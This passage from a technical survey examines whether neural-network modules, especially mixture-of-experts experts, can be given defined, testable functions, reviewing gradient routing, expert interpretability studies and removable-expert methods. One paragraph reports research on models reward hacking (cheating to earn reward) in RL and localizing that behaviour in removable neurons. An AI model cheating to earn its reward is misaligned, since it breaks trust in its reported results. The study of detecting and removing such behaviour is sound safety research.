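The function still lacks a performance limit. In MODA, the truck module produces a single number, the score for trucks, and the network picks the class with the highest score. A truck can be misclassified as a ship because the truck score is too low or the ship score is too high, and the design doesn't specify what either score should be. To determine which module has failed, the engineer would have to add limits, such as a minimum truck score for trucks and a maximum for everything else.

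Ngo and colleagues ran into this missing specification when they replaced weak modules. They took a module from a stronger network and used its score for one class in place of the weak network's own. Scores from different networks may not be on the same scale, so they also trained a small layer to adjust them. Accuracy on the replaced class then rose by an average of 12 points. This is encouraging for repair, one of the main reasons to want components, but the new module runs alongside the old network, so the change is closer to adding a component than replacing one.

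The labels also limit how fine the parts can be. They cover answers, such as "truck", but not the steps that lead to an answer, such as finding wheels or judging size. MODA can therefore produce a designed part for each output but not for each stage of the calculation.

### Routing updates by label

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets an engineer choose both a module's boundary and its function. A gradient is the set of weight changes that would reduce the error on an example, and gradient routing blocks some of these changes depending on the example's label. For example, an engineer could reserve a group of neurons for virology, so that in the layers containing the group, only its weights learn from virology text.

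Cloud and colleagues first tested this on a network that compresses a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then reconstructs it. They let the digits 0 to 4 shape only the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 only the last 16, with a penalty that kept the numbers small. They then trained a separate decoder on each half. The decoder trained on the last 16 numbers could reconstruct 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced almost the same blur every time. This separation isn't automatic, because a similar network trained on only one set of digits can reconstruct the other set fairly well.

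The results hardly varied over 20 training runs. Because the engineer chooses where each function goes, failure data from one training run could be relevant to the next.

#### What else gets into the module

In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the token "California" to a single position in the residual stream. That position also became associated with Oregon, Texas, Sacramento and other related words, although they hadn't routed any of these. They call this absorption. Once a region has learned something useful for the routed examples, it also helps with similar ones, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn the same thing.

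Absorption helps anyone who wants to remove a capability, because it collects examples that the labels missed. It also makes the module's actual function broader than the assigned one. An engineer who had written "predicts California" in the worksheet would find the module active on Texas and would have to decide whether that was a failure.

A module can also take on unrelated functions. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the prediction error by 1.69 on a set of texts about dangerous biology, but by 1.94 on general web text, so the supposed virology module was clearly also important for general text. An increase of 1.94 means that the model gives the correct token, on average, about a seventh of its previous probability.

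After brief retraining on general text and then on two virology examples, the error was still 0.18 above its original level on the biology texts but only 0.03 above it on general text. The virology knowledge had therefore been concentrated in the module, while the rest of the network could quickly take over the general functions. The most serious effect of losing the module is that the whole model stops working properly until someone repairs it, and an analyst who looked only at the results after retraining would miss this.

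This is because the routing worked in only one direction. It kept virology from shaping other neurons in those layers, but general text could still activate and train the virology neurons. In the digit experiment, neither half could learn from the other's digits, and the separation was much cleaner.

Excluding general text from the module completely also has a drawback. Cloud and colleagues compared gradient routing with a design in which one sub-network learns only from labelled examples and another learns from everything else. When some labels were missing, the second sub-network learned the unwanted material from the unlabelled examples, so deleting the first didn't remove it. Absorption couldn't occur because the first sub-network never processed those examples. An engineer therefore has to choose between a module that can absorb unwanted material from mislabelled examples and one that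 excludes other functions.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) compromise by dividing the training text into three groups. In their main experiment, they assigned biology to a small part of each layer in a model trained on Wikipedia.

| Training text | Module | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | On | Module only |
| 10% of other articles | Off | Everything else |
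| Remaining articles | On | All |

The second group trains the rest of the model to work without the module, and the third allows absorption. After Shilov and colleagues deleted the module, the model was about as good on general topics as an ordinary model trained with 5% less computing power. The loss was much more specific than in the virology experiment.

They also measured how much assigned knowledge ends up outside the module. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories, assigned Spanish to the module, and left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the module, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. Leakage was lower in larger models, although the largest in this comparison had only 64 million parameters.

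There is less evidence on whether other functions leak into the module. With no masks applied, Spanish text changed the module's weights much more strongly than English text, which suggests that the module mostly handled Spanish. The small loss on general topics shows that the rest of the model can work without the module, but the module may still have other functions. In the Wikipedia experiment, nine tenths of the non-biology articles could still use and train the biology module. Labels also apply to whole articles, so a biology module can learn anything biology articles have in common, including Latin names and a style of writing.

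Later work applies the same idea to other kinds of training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into reserved experts of a mixture-of-experts model and prevents the router from choosing them for general text during training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating. When a monitor detects cheating by an eight-billion-parameter model, only a removable set of added neurons learns from that attempt. The model cheated in up to 38% of attempts before these neurons were removed and hardly ever afterwards. Removing the same neurons from a model trained without routing left the rate at about 22%.

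These methods also suggest a different entry for the function column: the boundary contains the model's knowledge of biology so that an engineer can remove it. "Knows biology" is too vague to define a failure, but the engineer can state this function before training and set a limit, such as leakage of no more than 2%. The failure mode is then that too much biology remains after removal, a likely cause is mislabelled text, and the leakage test can detect the failure. These entries would fill most of a worksheet row, but they would cover only the module's removal, not what it might do wrong while it is still part of a running model.

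## What experts do in released mixture-of-experts models

The designers of a mixture-of-experts model have already divided it into modules, so an analyst can fill in the item column from the architecture. Each expert's function depends on training, and researchers who have examined trained models disagree about what the experts do.

Three early reports, all from 2024, disagreed about whether experts specialize by subject. Mixtral's developers looked for such specialization in the model, which has eight experts per layer. As *RouterInterp* recounts, they found no "obvious patterns in the assignment of experts based on the topic", and routing seemed to follow syntax more closely. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) discusses the other two reports. OpenMoE's developers found that an expert tended to receive the same tokens regardless of context, while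 OLMoE's developers found that texts on different subjects used clearly different sets of experts.

Differences between the models may explain some of the conflict. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that Mixtral's experts specialized little because its developers made them from an ordinary dense network. They also think OpenMoE had too little training. They compared which experts gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer, used for the word "apple" in everyday text and in programming text. The first layer used mostly the same experts for both, but later layers used increasingly different ones.

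Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde repeated Mixtral's test on gpt-oss-20b in *RouterInterp*. They used about 10 million tokens from 16 collections of text, such as scientific papers and code. For each expert, they divided each collection's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. If code makes up 10% of all tokens but 30% of an expert's tokens, the ratio is 3. A few experts had high ratios for code or papers, but most ratios were close to 1 or below it. An analyst who wrote "handles code" or "handles law" in the function column would therefore be wrong about most experts.

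### Experts as task specialists

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad domains or single tokens. One of their examples is an expert that closes brackets in LaTeX typesetting code.

They began with individual neurons, using a method called sparse probing:

1. Collect 5,000 tokens for a concept, such as "verb", half of which are examples of it.
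2. For each expert, keep only the tokens that the router sends there.
3. Find the k neurons whose average activity differs most between examples and non-examples.
4. Train a simple classifier to recognize the concept from those k neurons, then test it on tokens held back from training.

If the classifier works well with k = 1, a single neuron tracks the concept. Herbst and colleagues tested 58 concepts, including parts of speech, features of code and LaTeX, and simple properties such as capital letters. They compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones, using the best layer for each concept and, in the mixture-of-experts models, the best expert. They scored the classifiers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true examples it finds).

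One neuron was often almost as good as 64 in the mixture-of-experts models, but not in the dense ones. OLMoE-1B-7B did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses about seven times as many parameters on each token. Models that used a smaller fraction of their experts at a time also scored higher.

The comparison somewhat favors mixture-of-experts models, though. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, so its score for each concept is the best of 1,024, while OLMo-7B's is the best of 32. Each expert also receives only some of the 5,000 tokens, about 600 if the router spreads them evenly, and the best result from many small samples can be high by luck. If the router sends an expert mostly verbs, even a classifier that always predicts "verb" will score well. These effects would be stronger in models with many experts and few active ones, so they could account for part of that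 trend too.

Single-concept neurons also don't make a single-purpose expert. Each expert in OLMoE has 1,024 neurons, which could track hundreds of unrelated concepts.

#### Labels for whole experts

To describe experts as units, Herbst and colleagues measured how strongly each one changes the residual stream, calculated as the size of its output multiplied by its router weight. They ran two million tokens through the models and found the passages in which each expert had its strongest effects. For each expert, a language model read 20 of these passages and the next tokens that the expert's output made more likely, then wrote a one-sentence label. Another language model used the label to distinguish 10 more of the expert's strongest passages from 10 belonging to other experts.

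They labelled every expert in 14 layers of three models. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8, while always answering yes would score 0.67. According to the labels, one expert in OLMoE's early layers completes chemical and biological word endings, another continues the language of patents, and one in a late layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B deals with the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

An expert's task may be hard to infer from the tokens it receives. Herbst and colleagues sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens and compared each expert's mix of clusters with the average for its layer. They scored the difference from 0 (identical mixes) to 1 (no clusters in common). The table shows three experts.

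| Label | Received, 10 clusters | Received, 5,000 clusters | Promoted, 10 clusters | Promoted, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing game terms | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Asian and African names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The game expert mostly receives ordinary words such as "and" and "of", but it promotes words such as "raid", "dungeon" and "damage". The score doesn't account for context, so the router may well be sending "and" to this expert specifically when the word appears in a text about games. The expert for names is the opposite, with distinctive input and varied output.

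Herbst and colleagues take the higher scores with 5,000 clusters as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks rather than cover broad domains. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because splitting clusters more finely can reveal differences but never hide them, so scores tend to rise for any expert that isn't average. The contrast between what an expert receives and what it promotes is more informative. It suggests that an FMEA's function column should describe outputs as well as inputs.

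#### Testing the labels

A language model wrote 20 test cases for each of 30 OLMoE experts, using only the expert's label. For example, in "the elephant in the room", one expert should be active on the second "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases, the expert being tested was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router did not select it 80% of the time.

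Both results are weaker than they sound, because OLMoE uses only 8 of its 64 experts on each token. The other 56 contribute nothing, so a chosen expert ranks in the top eight unless it makes the expected word less likely. A router that chose at random would leave out any given expert 87.5% of the time. The test therefore mainly shows that the labels predict when the router chooses an expert, at least on sentences written to fit them.

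Herbst and colleagues call this causal attribution, but they didn't switch off any experts. An analyst would still need to do that to fill in the effect column. Herbst and colleagues recommend such tests, warning that a short label can hide how an expert depends on the prompt or on other experts.

Their failed labels show how errors could enter a worksheet. One OLMoE expert handles verbs that follow words such as "to" and "can". It was labeled as predicting verbs of achievement and overcoming because a few of the 20 passages contained words such as "defeat" and "prevail". The label matched only one of the expert's 10 test passages. An analyst who used the label as the expert's function would record a failure whenever the expert helped to predict "call" or "raise", even though predicting such verbs is its normal function.

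### Experts with several unrelated roles

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde argue instead that each expert handles a collection of narrow, largely unrelated subjects, a pattern they call superposed specialization. Text contains far more narrow subjects than a layer has experts, so every expert has to handle several.

They give two reasons why the subjects in one expert might be unrelated. Subjects that rarely appear together are less likely to interfere with each other inside the expert. Load balancing may also break up related subjects by spreading each batch of training text over all the experts, so each expert gets a piece of medicine from one batch and a piece of law from another.

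To test this, they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few features, chosen from tens of thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. The test has four steps:

1. For each expert, find the 20 features that do most to make the router choose it.
2. Have a language model describe each feature from the texts that activate it most.
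3. Sort the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.
4. Count how many clusters the expert's 20 features fall into.

An expert with one coherent domain should have all its features in one cluster. Twenty features placed at random among 50 clusters would occupy 50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) = 16.6 of them on average. In the deepest layer tested in each model, an expert's features occupied an average of 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. An expert's features are therefore more closely related than a random selection, but they don't all belong to one domain.

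The count may overstate how mixed the experts are. A domain such as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 clusters, so expecting an expert to stay within one cluster is a strict standard. The count also doesn't show how an expert's features are distributed. An expert with ten features in one cluster and one in each of ten others would occupy 11 clusters, although half of its features concern the same thing. The method also assigns each feature to only one expert, so experts that share a subject have to split that subject's features.

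One expert in gpt-oss-20b, for example, responds to words for injuries such as "bruised", punctuation in code and mathematics, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. It is hard to describe all of these with one verb and one noun.

#### How well descriptions predict routing

Lasy and colleagues developed a method, also called RouterInterp, for describing such experts. For each of 45 features, the method gives a language model passages where the feature is active, including some where the router chooses the expert and some where it doesn't. The model combines its findings into one description. Another language model then uses the description to predict whether the router chose the expert in each of 100 new passages. The router chose it in 15 of them.

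On gpt-oss-20b, the descriptions had an average F1 score of 0.49. Lists of the 100 tokens that each expert receives most often scored 0.30, and always answering yes would score 0.26. On OLMoE, the descriptions scored 0.60 and the token lists scored 0.34.

A score of 0.49 is a clear improvement on token lists but still a poor basis for a worksheet. In one version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, average precision was 0.47 and average recall was 0.64. At those rates, a description would correctly flag about 10 of the 15 true cases and wrongly flag about 11 other passages. If an analyst used it to decide when the expert should be active, more than half of the alarms for a missing expert would be false.

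The descriptions are only part of the problem. When the researchers trained a classifier directly on the features instead, it reached 0.73 in a middle layer of gpt-oss-20b, although this was a different test, on single tokens. Routing therefore seems to have more order than the descriptions capture.

Lasy and colleagues also had two people judge 150 passages using the descriptions. The two agreed on 81% of the passages, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.49. Although the sample is small, the result is directly relevant to whether two analysts reading the same function column would reach the same verdict.

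### Strongest effects or everything routed

Herbst and colleagues studied what an expert writes when its effects are strongest, while Lasy and colleagues studied what makes the router choose it at all. In OLMoE, each expert processes on average about 250,000 of every two million tokens, and Herbst and colleagues based each label on 20 passages where the expert's effects were strongest. An expert could close LaTeX brackets in all 20 and do many other things on the rest of its tokens with weaker effects, so both accounts could be right about the same expert.

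Lasy and colleagues applied their own test to the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues, which scored 0.31 on OLMoE and 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, the labels were so narrow that they scored zero. The newer test has fewer true cases and a stricter judge, so the drop from 0.8 doesn't measure how much the labels miss. But it does suggest that a label based on an expert's strongest responses describes little of its ordinary behavior.

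For a list of failure modes, an expert's full range of tasks matters more than its most striking one. An expert can fail on any token it processes, so an analyst who knows only the most striking task will leave out most of the ways it can go wrong. To recognize premature operation, the first item on the military checklist, the analyst has to know when the router should choose the expert. If the router should choose it for injuries, code, brand names and diodes, but the entry mentions only injuries, normal operation on the other three will look like a fault.

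The strongest effects are still useful for the effect and severity columns, since a weak contribution may not change the model's answer. But an analyst would want a list of everything an expert does, with the size of each effect, and neither method provides this. Knowing that an expert takes part in some behaviour isn't enough either. For example, removing a few experts can change whether a model refuses a request, but those experts probably do other things too.

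### Why similar tokens reach the same experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick study why experts specialize and attribute most of the specialization to causes outside the experts. The router computes its scores by multiplying a token's hidden state, the list of numbers that describes the token at that layer, by a fixed table of weights, so small changes in the hidden state can cause only small changes in the scores.

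Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, a and b, and a layer has two experts. The router gives the first expert a score of a and the second a score of −a.

- Tokens with states (2, 1) and (2.1, 1) get scores of (2, −2) and (2.1, −2.1). The states are similar, so the scores are too, and both tokens go to the first expert.
- Tokens with states (2, 1) and (2, 9) are very different, but both get scores of (2, −2), because this router ignores b.

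In general, the distance between two tokens' scores is at most the distance between their hidden states multiplied by the largest factor by which the router can stretch any difference. In the example, that factor is √2, so states 0.1 apart can have scores at most 0.14 apart. This simple limit is usually far too generous, because it allows for directions in which real hidden states hardly vary. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tighten it by considering mainly the directions in which they vary most:

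‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ × ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + remainder

Here P is the router's table of weights, hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden states, and Π keeps only the main directions. The remainder is small when those directions account for nearly all the variation.

In five models, tokens with similar hidden states got similar scores, but tokens with different hidden states sometimes did too. The same held for whole passages. Passages of mathematics had hidden states unlike those of general web text, which would explain why researchers find experts that favour certain subjects.

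However, the limit applies directly only to scores, so a tiny change can still affect which experts are chosen if two are almost tied for the last place. The argument shows that an expert can favour a subject only if the hidden states distinguish that subject. It doesn't show that specialization by subject is a myth, as the title suggests, but it does mean that explaining such specialization requires looking at the earlier layers that produce those states. An analyst can therefore add a misleading hidden state from an earlier layer to the cause column, since it may lead the router to choose the wrong expert even if the router and the expert are both working normally.

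#### What load balancing removes

The same paper proposes an explanation for how load balancing changes what experts specialize in. It treats each token's hidden state as a part shared by all tokens plus a part specific to that token, so the router's scores also have a shared part and an individual part.

If the shared part adds 3 to the first expert's score and nothing to the second's, while the individual parts add or subtract 1, the first expert's score is at least 2 and the second's is at most 1, so every token goes to the first expert. To even out the load, training has to make the shared part add the same amount to both scores. The choice of expert then depends only on the individual parts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a version of this for a simplified penalty and small scores.

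The shared part depends on the batch. In a batch that covers many subjects, it might be general features of language, which the router can ignore with little loss. In a batch of medical text, it includes the fact that the text is medical, so the router learns to ignore the feature that would let an expert specialize in medicine. This fits the experiment by Falke and colleagues in which experts specialized more by language when load balancing covered more sequences.

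In gpt-oss-20b, whose developers used a load-balancing penalty, the router suppressed the shared direction in deeper layers, where hidden states become more alike. The researchers found no such suppression in Trinity-Mini, whose developers balanced the load without the penalty. The two models were also trained with different algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the balancing method.

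Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick conclude that understanding experts is at least as hard as understanding hidden states, partly because they found that expert use varies between models and changes as a model generates text.

### Experts that every subject uses

Some experts seem to be used for all kinds of input. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine domains. They measured the average weight the router gave each expert in each domain, and looked for experts that ranked among the top choices in more than 80% of the domains. From these, they kept the ones with the best combinations of high and steady ranks, and called them a "standing committee".

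They examined three models and gave details for three layers of each. The committees in these layers had two to five members and received 30% to 70% of the routing weight. The highest share was in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where four of a layer's 64 routed experts received 70.5%, even though the model also has two shared experts that its designers added to take over common work. *What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that general experts dominated in three older models, including Mixtral, and that experts with a clear preference for one domain were a small minority.

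Wang, Xu and colleagues then prevented DeepSeek-V2-Lite's router from using the committee in one layer at a time. The table shows the results on MMLU.

| Layer with its committee removed | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

Each question has four answer choices, so a model that had only forgotten the facts should still get about 25% right by guessing. The much lower scores suggest that the damaged model often failed to produce a usable answer. An analyst could enter this failure under effect with a high severity rating, but it doesn't show what the committee does beyond being needed for answering. Wang, Xu and colleagues also didn't systematically compare removing the committee with removing random experts, or other experts that the router uses equally often.

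#### Are the same experts really used everywhere?

The choice of test may have exaggerated how many experts the domains share. By default, Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way, often with a request for the answer. The hidden states at that point are probably similar, and the router sends similar hidden states to similar experts. A chemistry question and a law question might therefore use the same experts at the final token but different ones at earlier words such as "benzene" or "tort". Supplementary tests on general web text broaden the finding somewhat, but they don't settle this point.

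Membership also depends on how many experts the model uses per token. OLMoE normally uses eight. When the researchers reduced this to six, only 39% of the original committee members remained, and with four, only 17% remained. An analyst who listed the committee as a component would first have to fix the number of experts per token, and would have to redo the list if an engineer changed it.

Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that the committee's experts handle reasoning and grammar, while other experts supply specialized knowledge. They found that words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" went to the same committee experts in several domains. This is weak evidence that these experts handle reasoning, because it shows only which tokens they receive, and "the" appears in nearly every sentence.

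Hu and colleagues provide some evidence that the less widely used experts matter too. When they reduced the routing scores of DeepSeek-MoE's domain experts by a fifth, the model's accuracy at recognizing emotions in dialogue fell from 61% to 56%. Increasing the scores by a fifth raised accuracy to 62%. Reducing the scores is a milder test than removing the experts, and it imitates degraded output, a failure that removal doesn't cover.

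### Subjects spread across several experts

An expert can handle many subjects without using the same neurons for all of them. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored each neuron by combining its activity, the weight the router gives its expert, and the strength of its outgoing connections. In six models, they selected the highest-scoring 6.25% of neurons in each layer on various kinds of text, such as mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese.

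The neurons selected using two samples of the same kind of text overlapped by 58 to 74%. For different kinds of text, the overlap was 15 to 24%, compared with about 6% for random sets. The neurons that mattered within each expert also overlapped between samples, so the router choosing the same experts does not fully explain the pattern.

The neurons were unevenly distributed among the experts. For a given kind of text, 13 to 23% of experts held an unusually large number of the neurons selected only for that text, and together these experts held 66 to 83% of those neurons. The router also used these experts more for that kind of text. An expert can therefore partly specialize in medicine while many of its neurons serve other subjects, which would explain why some researchers find domain experts and others don't.

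Task format also affected which neurons were selected. Multiple-choice and free-form text with similar content shared only 35% of their selected neurons, while samples in the same format shared 61 to 67%. This is another reason to be cautious about a committee identified using an exam whose questions all have the same format.

An analyst could list a set of neurons, such as those for medicine, instead of a whole expert. The function column would be easier to fill in, but the set would cross the boundaries the designers drew. The router selects whole experts, so it can't leave out the medical neurons in 20 experts while keeping the other neurons in those experts. The medical neurons also share their experts' inputs and routing weights with neurons for other subjects, so one bad routing decision would appear as a cause in many rows. A high score shows that a neuron contributes a lot to medical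 text, but not what it contributes, so the analyst would still have to find out what the model loses without it.

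## Training mixture-of-experts models for usable modules

An ordinary mixture-of-experts model has no group of whole experts that an analyst could call its medical part. Several research groups have tried to create such parts during training, either by making related text use the same experts or by assigning each expert a subject in advance.

### One pool of experts for each document

The tokens in a document usually concern the same subject. Wang, Bhagia and Min make use of this in EMO, whose training forces all the tokens in a document to choose from one pool of experts. Each expert layer forms its pool as follows:

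1. The router computes its usual probabilities for every token in the document.
2. The layer averages them over the document and keeps the d experts with the highest averages.
3. It sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1.
4. Each token uses the k experts with the highest remaining probabilities.

Suppose a layer has four experts, a document has three tokens, d = 2 and k = 1:

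| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second token | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Third token | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The pool consists of experts 1 and 2. The third token would normally go to expert 4, but now goes to expert 2 with a weight of 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. The model receives no label for the document's subject. If the method works, documents on the same subject come to use similar pools because training has made the same experts useful for them.

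The pool size varies randomly from document to document, between 8 and 127 experts. In shorter training runs with a fixed pool of 32, the model scored 36.6% on MMLU when it ran with 32 experts but only 33.6% with all 128. With random sizes, it scored 37.0% and 38.1%. A fixed size therefore creates the problem that Rossigneux and Haroun had with their competitive modules, which did worse when they all ran at once.

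Load balancing worked against specialization by language in the experiment by Falke and colleagues, and it can work against the pools too if it covers too little text. The usual load-balancing penalty covers only the few documents that one processor handles at a time, and training became unstable when Wang and colleagues used it. They instead counted how often the router chose each expert across documents on many processors, which lets each document stay within its own pool.

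### Running EMO with a few of its experts

EMO has 14 billion parameters, about one billion of which are active for each token. Each expert layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert. Wang and colleagues trained it on a trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more in a final phase. They also trained a standard model with the same architecture on the same text.

To find the pool for a subject, they ran sample questions through the finished model, averaged the router's probabilities, and kept the highest-ranking experts in each layer. They did this for 16 subject categories in MMLU, 13 in the harder MMLU-Pro, and the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. The table shows EMO's average accuracy with pools of different sizes and no further training.

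| Experts kept | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 |

EMO loses about 1 point when only a quarter of its experts are kept and about 3 when only an eighth are kept. The standard model loses about 10 and 15 points, respectively. Pools of randomly chosen experts soon do no better than guessing, so the choice of experts matters as well as their number.

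These losses are larger than they look because guessing gives 25% on MMLU. The full model scores only 17.8 points above chance, and it loses 2.9 of those points, about a sixth, with 16 experts. The comparison with the standard model still holds, since a loss of 15 points would remove almost all of that model's advantage over guessing. EMO is also a weak model that solves only 12% of the arithmetic problems, so it is unclear whether pools can contain more difficult skills.

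Some sample answers suggest that the two models fail differently when few experts remain. One question was how much Tom pays in a year for four car washes a month at $15 each. With eight experts, the standard model produced a meaningless string of numbers. EMO answered $60, the cost for one month. An analyst might give EMO's failure a worse detection rating, because a plausible wrong answer is harder to notice than gibberish.

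#### The cost to the full model

Wang and colleagues describe the full EMO as matching the standard model, but it is slightly behind on four of five sets of tests:

| Test | Standard | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO was behind on the same four in a pair of shorter training runs, so the cost is probably real, though small.

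ModuleFormer, an earlier model with the same goal, did less well. Yikang Shen and colleagues introduced it in 2023 with a training objective that rewards mutual information between tokens and experts, much as Rossigneux and Haroun's loss does for photographs and blocks of neurons. When Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the model, their version did no better than a standard one and got much worse with fewer than 40% of its experts. This may be because the objective treats each token separately, so an expert for prepositions satisfies it as well as an expert for medicine does.

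Developers may not have to train a model from scratch to get pools. Wang and colleagues also applied the pool rule to the standard model for only the final 50 billion tokens of training. With 32 experts, this model scored 38.8% on MMLU, compared with 41.4% for EMO.

### Subjects in the pools

Wang and colleagues sorted the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents into 32 clusters by which experts the router favoured. A language model then labelled each cluster. The standard model's clusters had labels such as "prepositions" and "definite articles", which fits the argument by Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick that routing follows the similarity of hidden states. EMO's clusters had labels such as "health, medical & wellness" and "US politics & elections".

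The pool rule explains part of this, because it makes all the tokens in a document share a pool of experts during training. The more interesting result is that different medical documents use the same experts, which the rule doesn't require. The first tokens of documents form a separate cluster, whatever the subject, because the model has no context yet. An analyst could list first-token processing as a separate operating mode.

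In a larger test, Wang and colleagues compared expert use across 20 million documents from 24 subject areas. They scored each pair of areas by cosine similarity, where 0 means no experts in common and 1 means identical use. Most pairs scored above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO. Early layers distinguished the subjects poorly in both models, so EMO's expert pools are more separate in the later layers.

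### What a working pool leaves open

If the mathematics pool can answer mathematics questions without the other experts, then the pool and the parts of the model that always run are together sufficient for mathematics. Csordás and colleagues also ran the reverse test with inverted masks, but Wang and colleagues report no equivalent for EMO, so the experts outside the mathematics pool might be able to do mathematics too.

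There is some indirect evidence against this. Random pools did badly, which suggests that most groups of experts can't do the task, although experts that seldom ran together in training might fail for that reason alone. Small pools also did relatively badly on MMLU's "other" category, a mixture of subjects. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that abilities have become localized. The result shows that a small pool can't cover many subjects at once, but not that a subject is missing from the rest of the model.

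A pool may also have several functions, because pools can share experts. In a layer with 128 experts and 16 pools of 32, each expert belongs to four pools on average. With pools of 16, the average is still two. The pools could be separate only if each had about eight experts, and EMO loses nearly 7 points on MMLU at that size. An analyst who lists a mathematics pool and a physics pool as two components would therefore list some experts twice, and a fault in one of those experts could appear in both rows.

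The boundary also depends on the sample questions. One question was enough to choose a good pool when its prompt included worked examples. But on GSM8K the pools got better as the number of sample questions fell, and the format of the questions sometimes also mattered. The item column would have to record the size of the pool and the questions used to select it, because "the mathematics pool" doesn't identify a fixed set of experts.

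### Switching a subject off

Wang and colleagues suggest two further uses for pools but leave them to future work. Developers could switch off a subject, such as gambling in an application for children. They could also monitor which pools are active and look more closely at, for example, a mathematics answer that relies on the experts for creative writing.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* reports the closest later test of switching off a subject, using other models. Its method, REX, adds eight removable experts for hazardous knowledge to each expert layer of a released model. In a Qwen model, removing these experts after training lowered accuracy on a hazardous-biology test by 48 points, but accuracy on MMLU by less than 3. In another model, removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts had almost no effect on the biology test. The loss is therefore specific to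 the added experts, so the effect column can list it as the effect of removing them.

However, much of the knowledge was at first outside the added experts. When the researchers removed these experts from the second model after the initial training, its biology score fell only from 79% to 64%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. According to *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, the remaining knowledge was in the original experts, attention and the shared expert. The researchers needed another round of training to suppress it. Shilov and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty by assigning knowledge to a module while the model was first learning it, whereas REX starts with a model in which the knowledge is already spread out.

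The removal also affected related subjects. Biology and health make up 15% of MMLU's questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the points lost on the benchmark. An analyst would need to list weaker answers to ordinary medical questions among the removal's effects.

The results also suggest a problem with monitoring experts by their activity. In one model, the router gave the biology experts about a fifth of its weight on general text, yet removing them lowered the MMLU score by only a point. An expert can be active without contributing much to the answer, so alarms based on activity alone could often be false.

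### Experts with an assigned subject

Engineers can also choose each expert's subject before training it. A subject chosen this way is closer to a designed function than EMO's subjects are, because those emerge during training and researchers label them afterwards.

Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, trained three copies of the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 separately, one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They then combined the feed-forward networks of the three copies and the original as four experts in one model, averaged all the other weights, and trained the combined model on all the data. The router sent each token to two experts.

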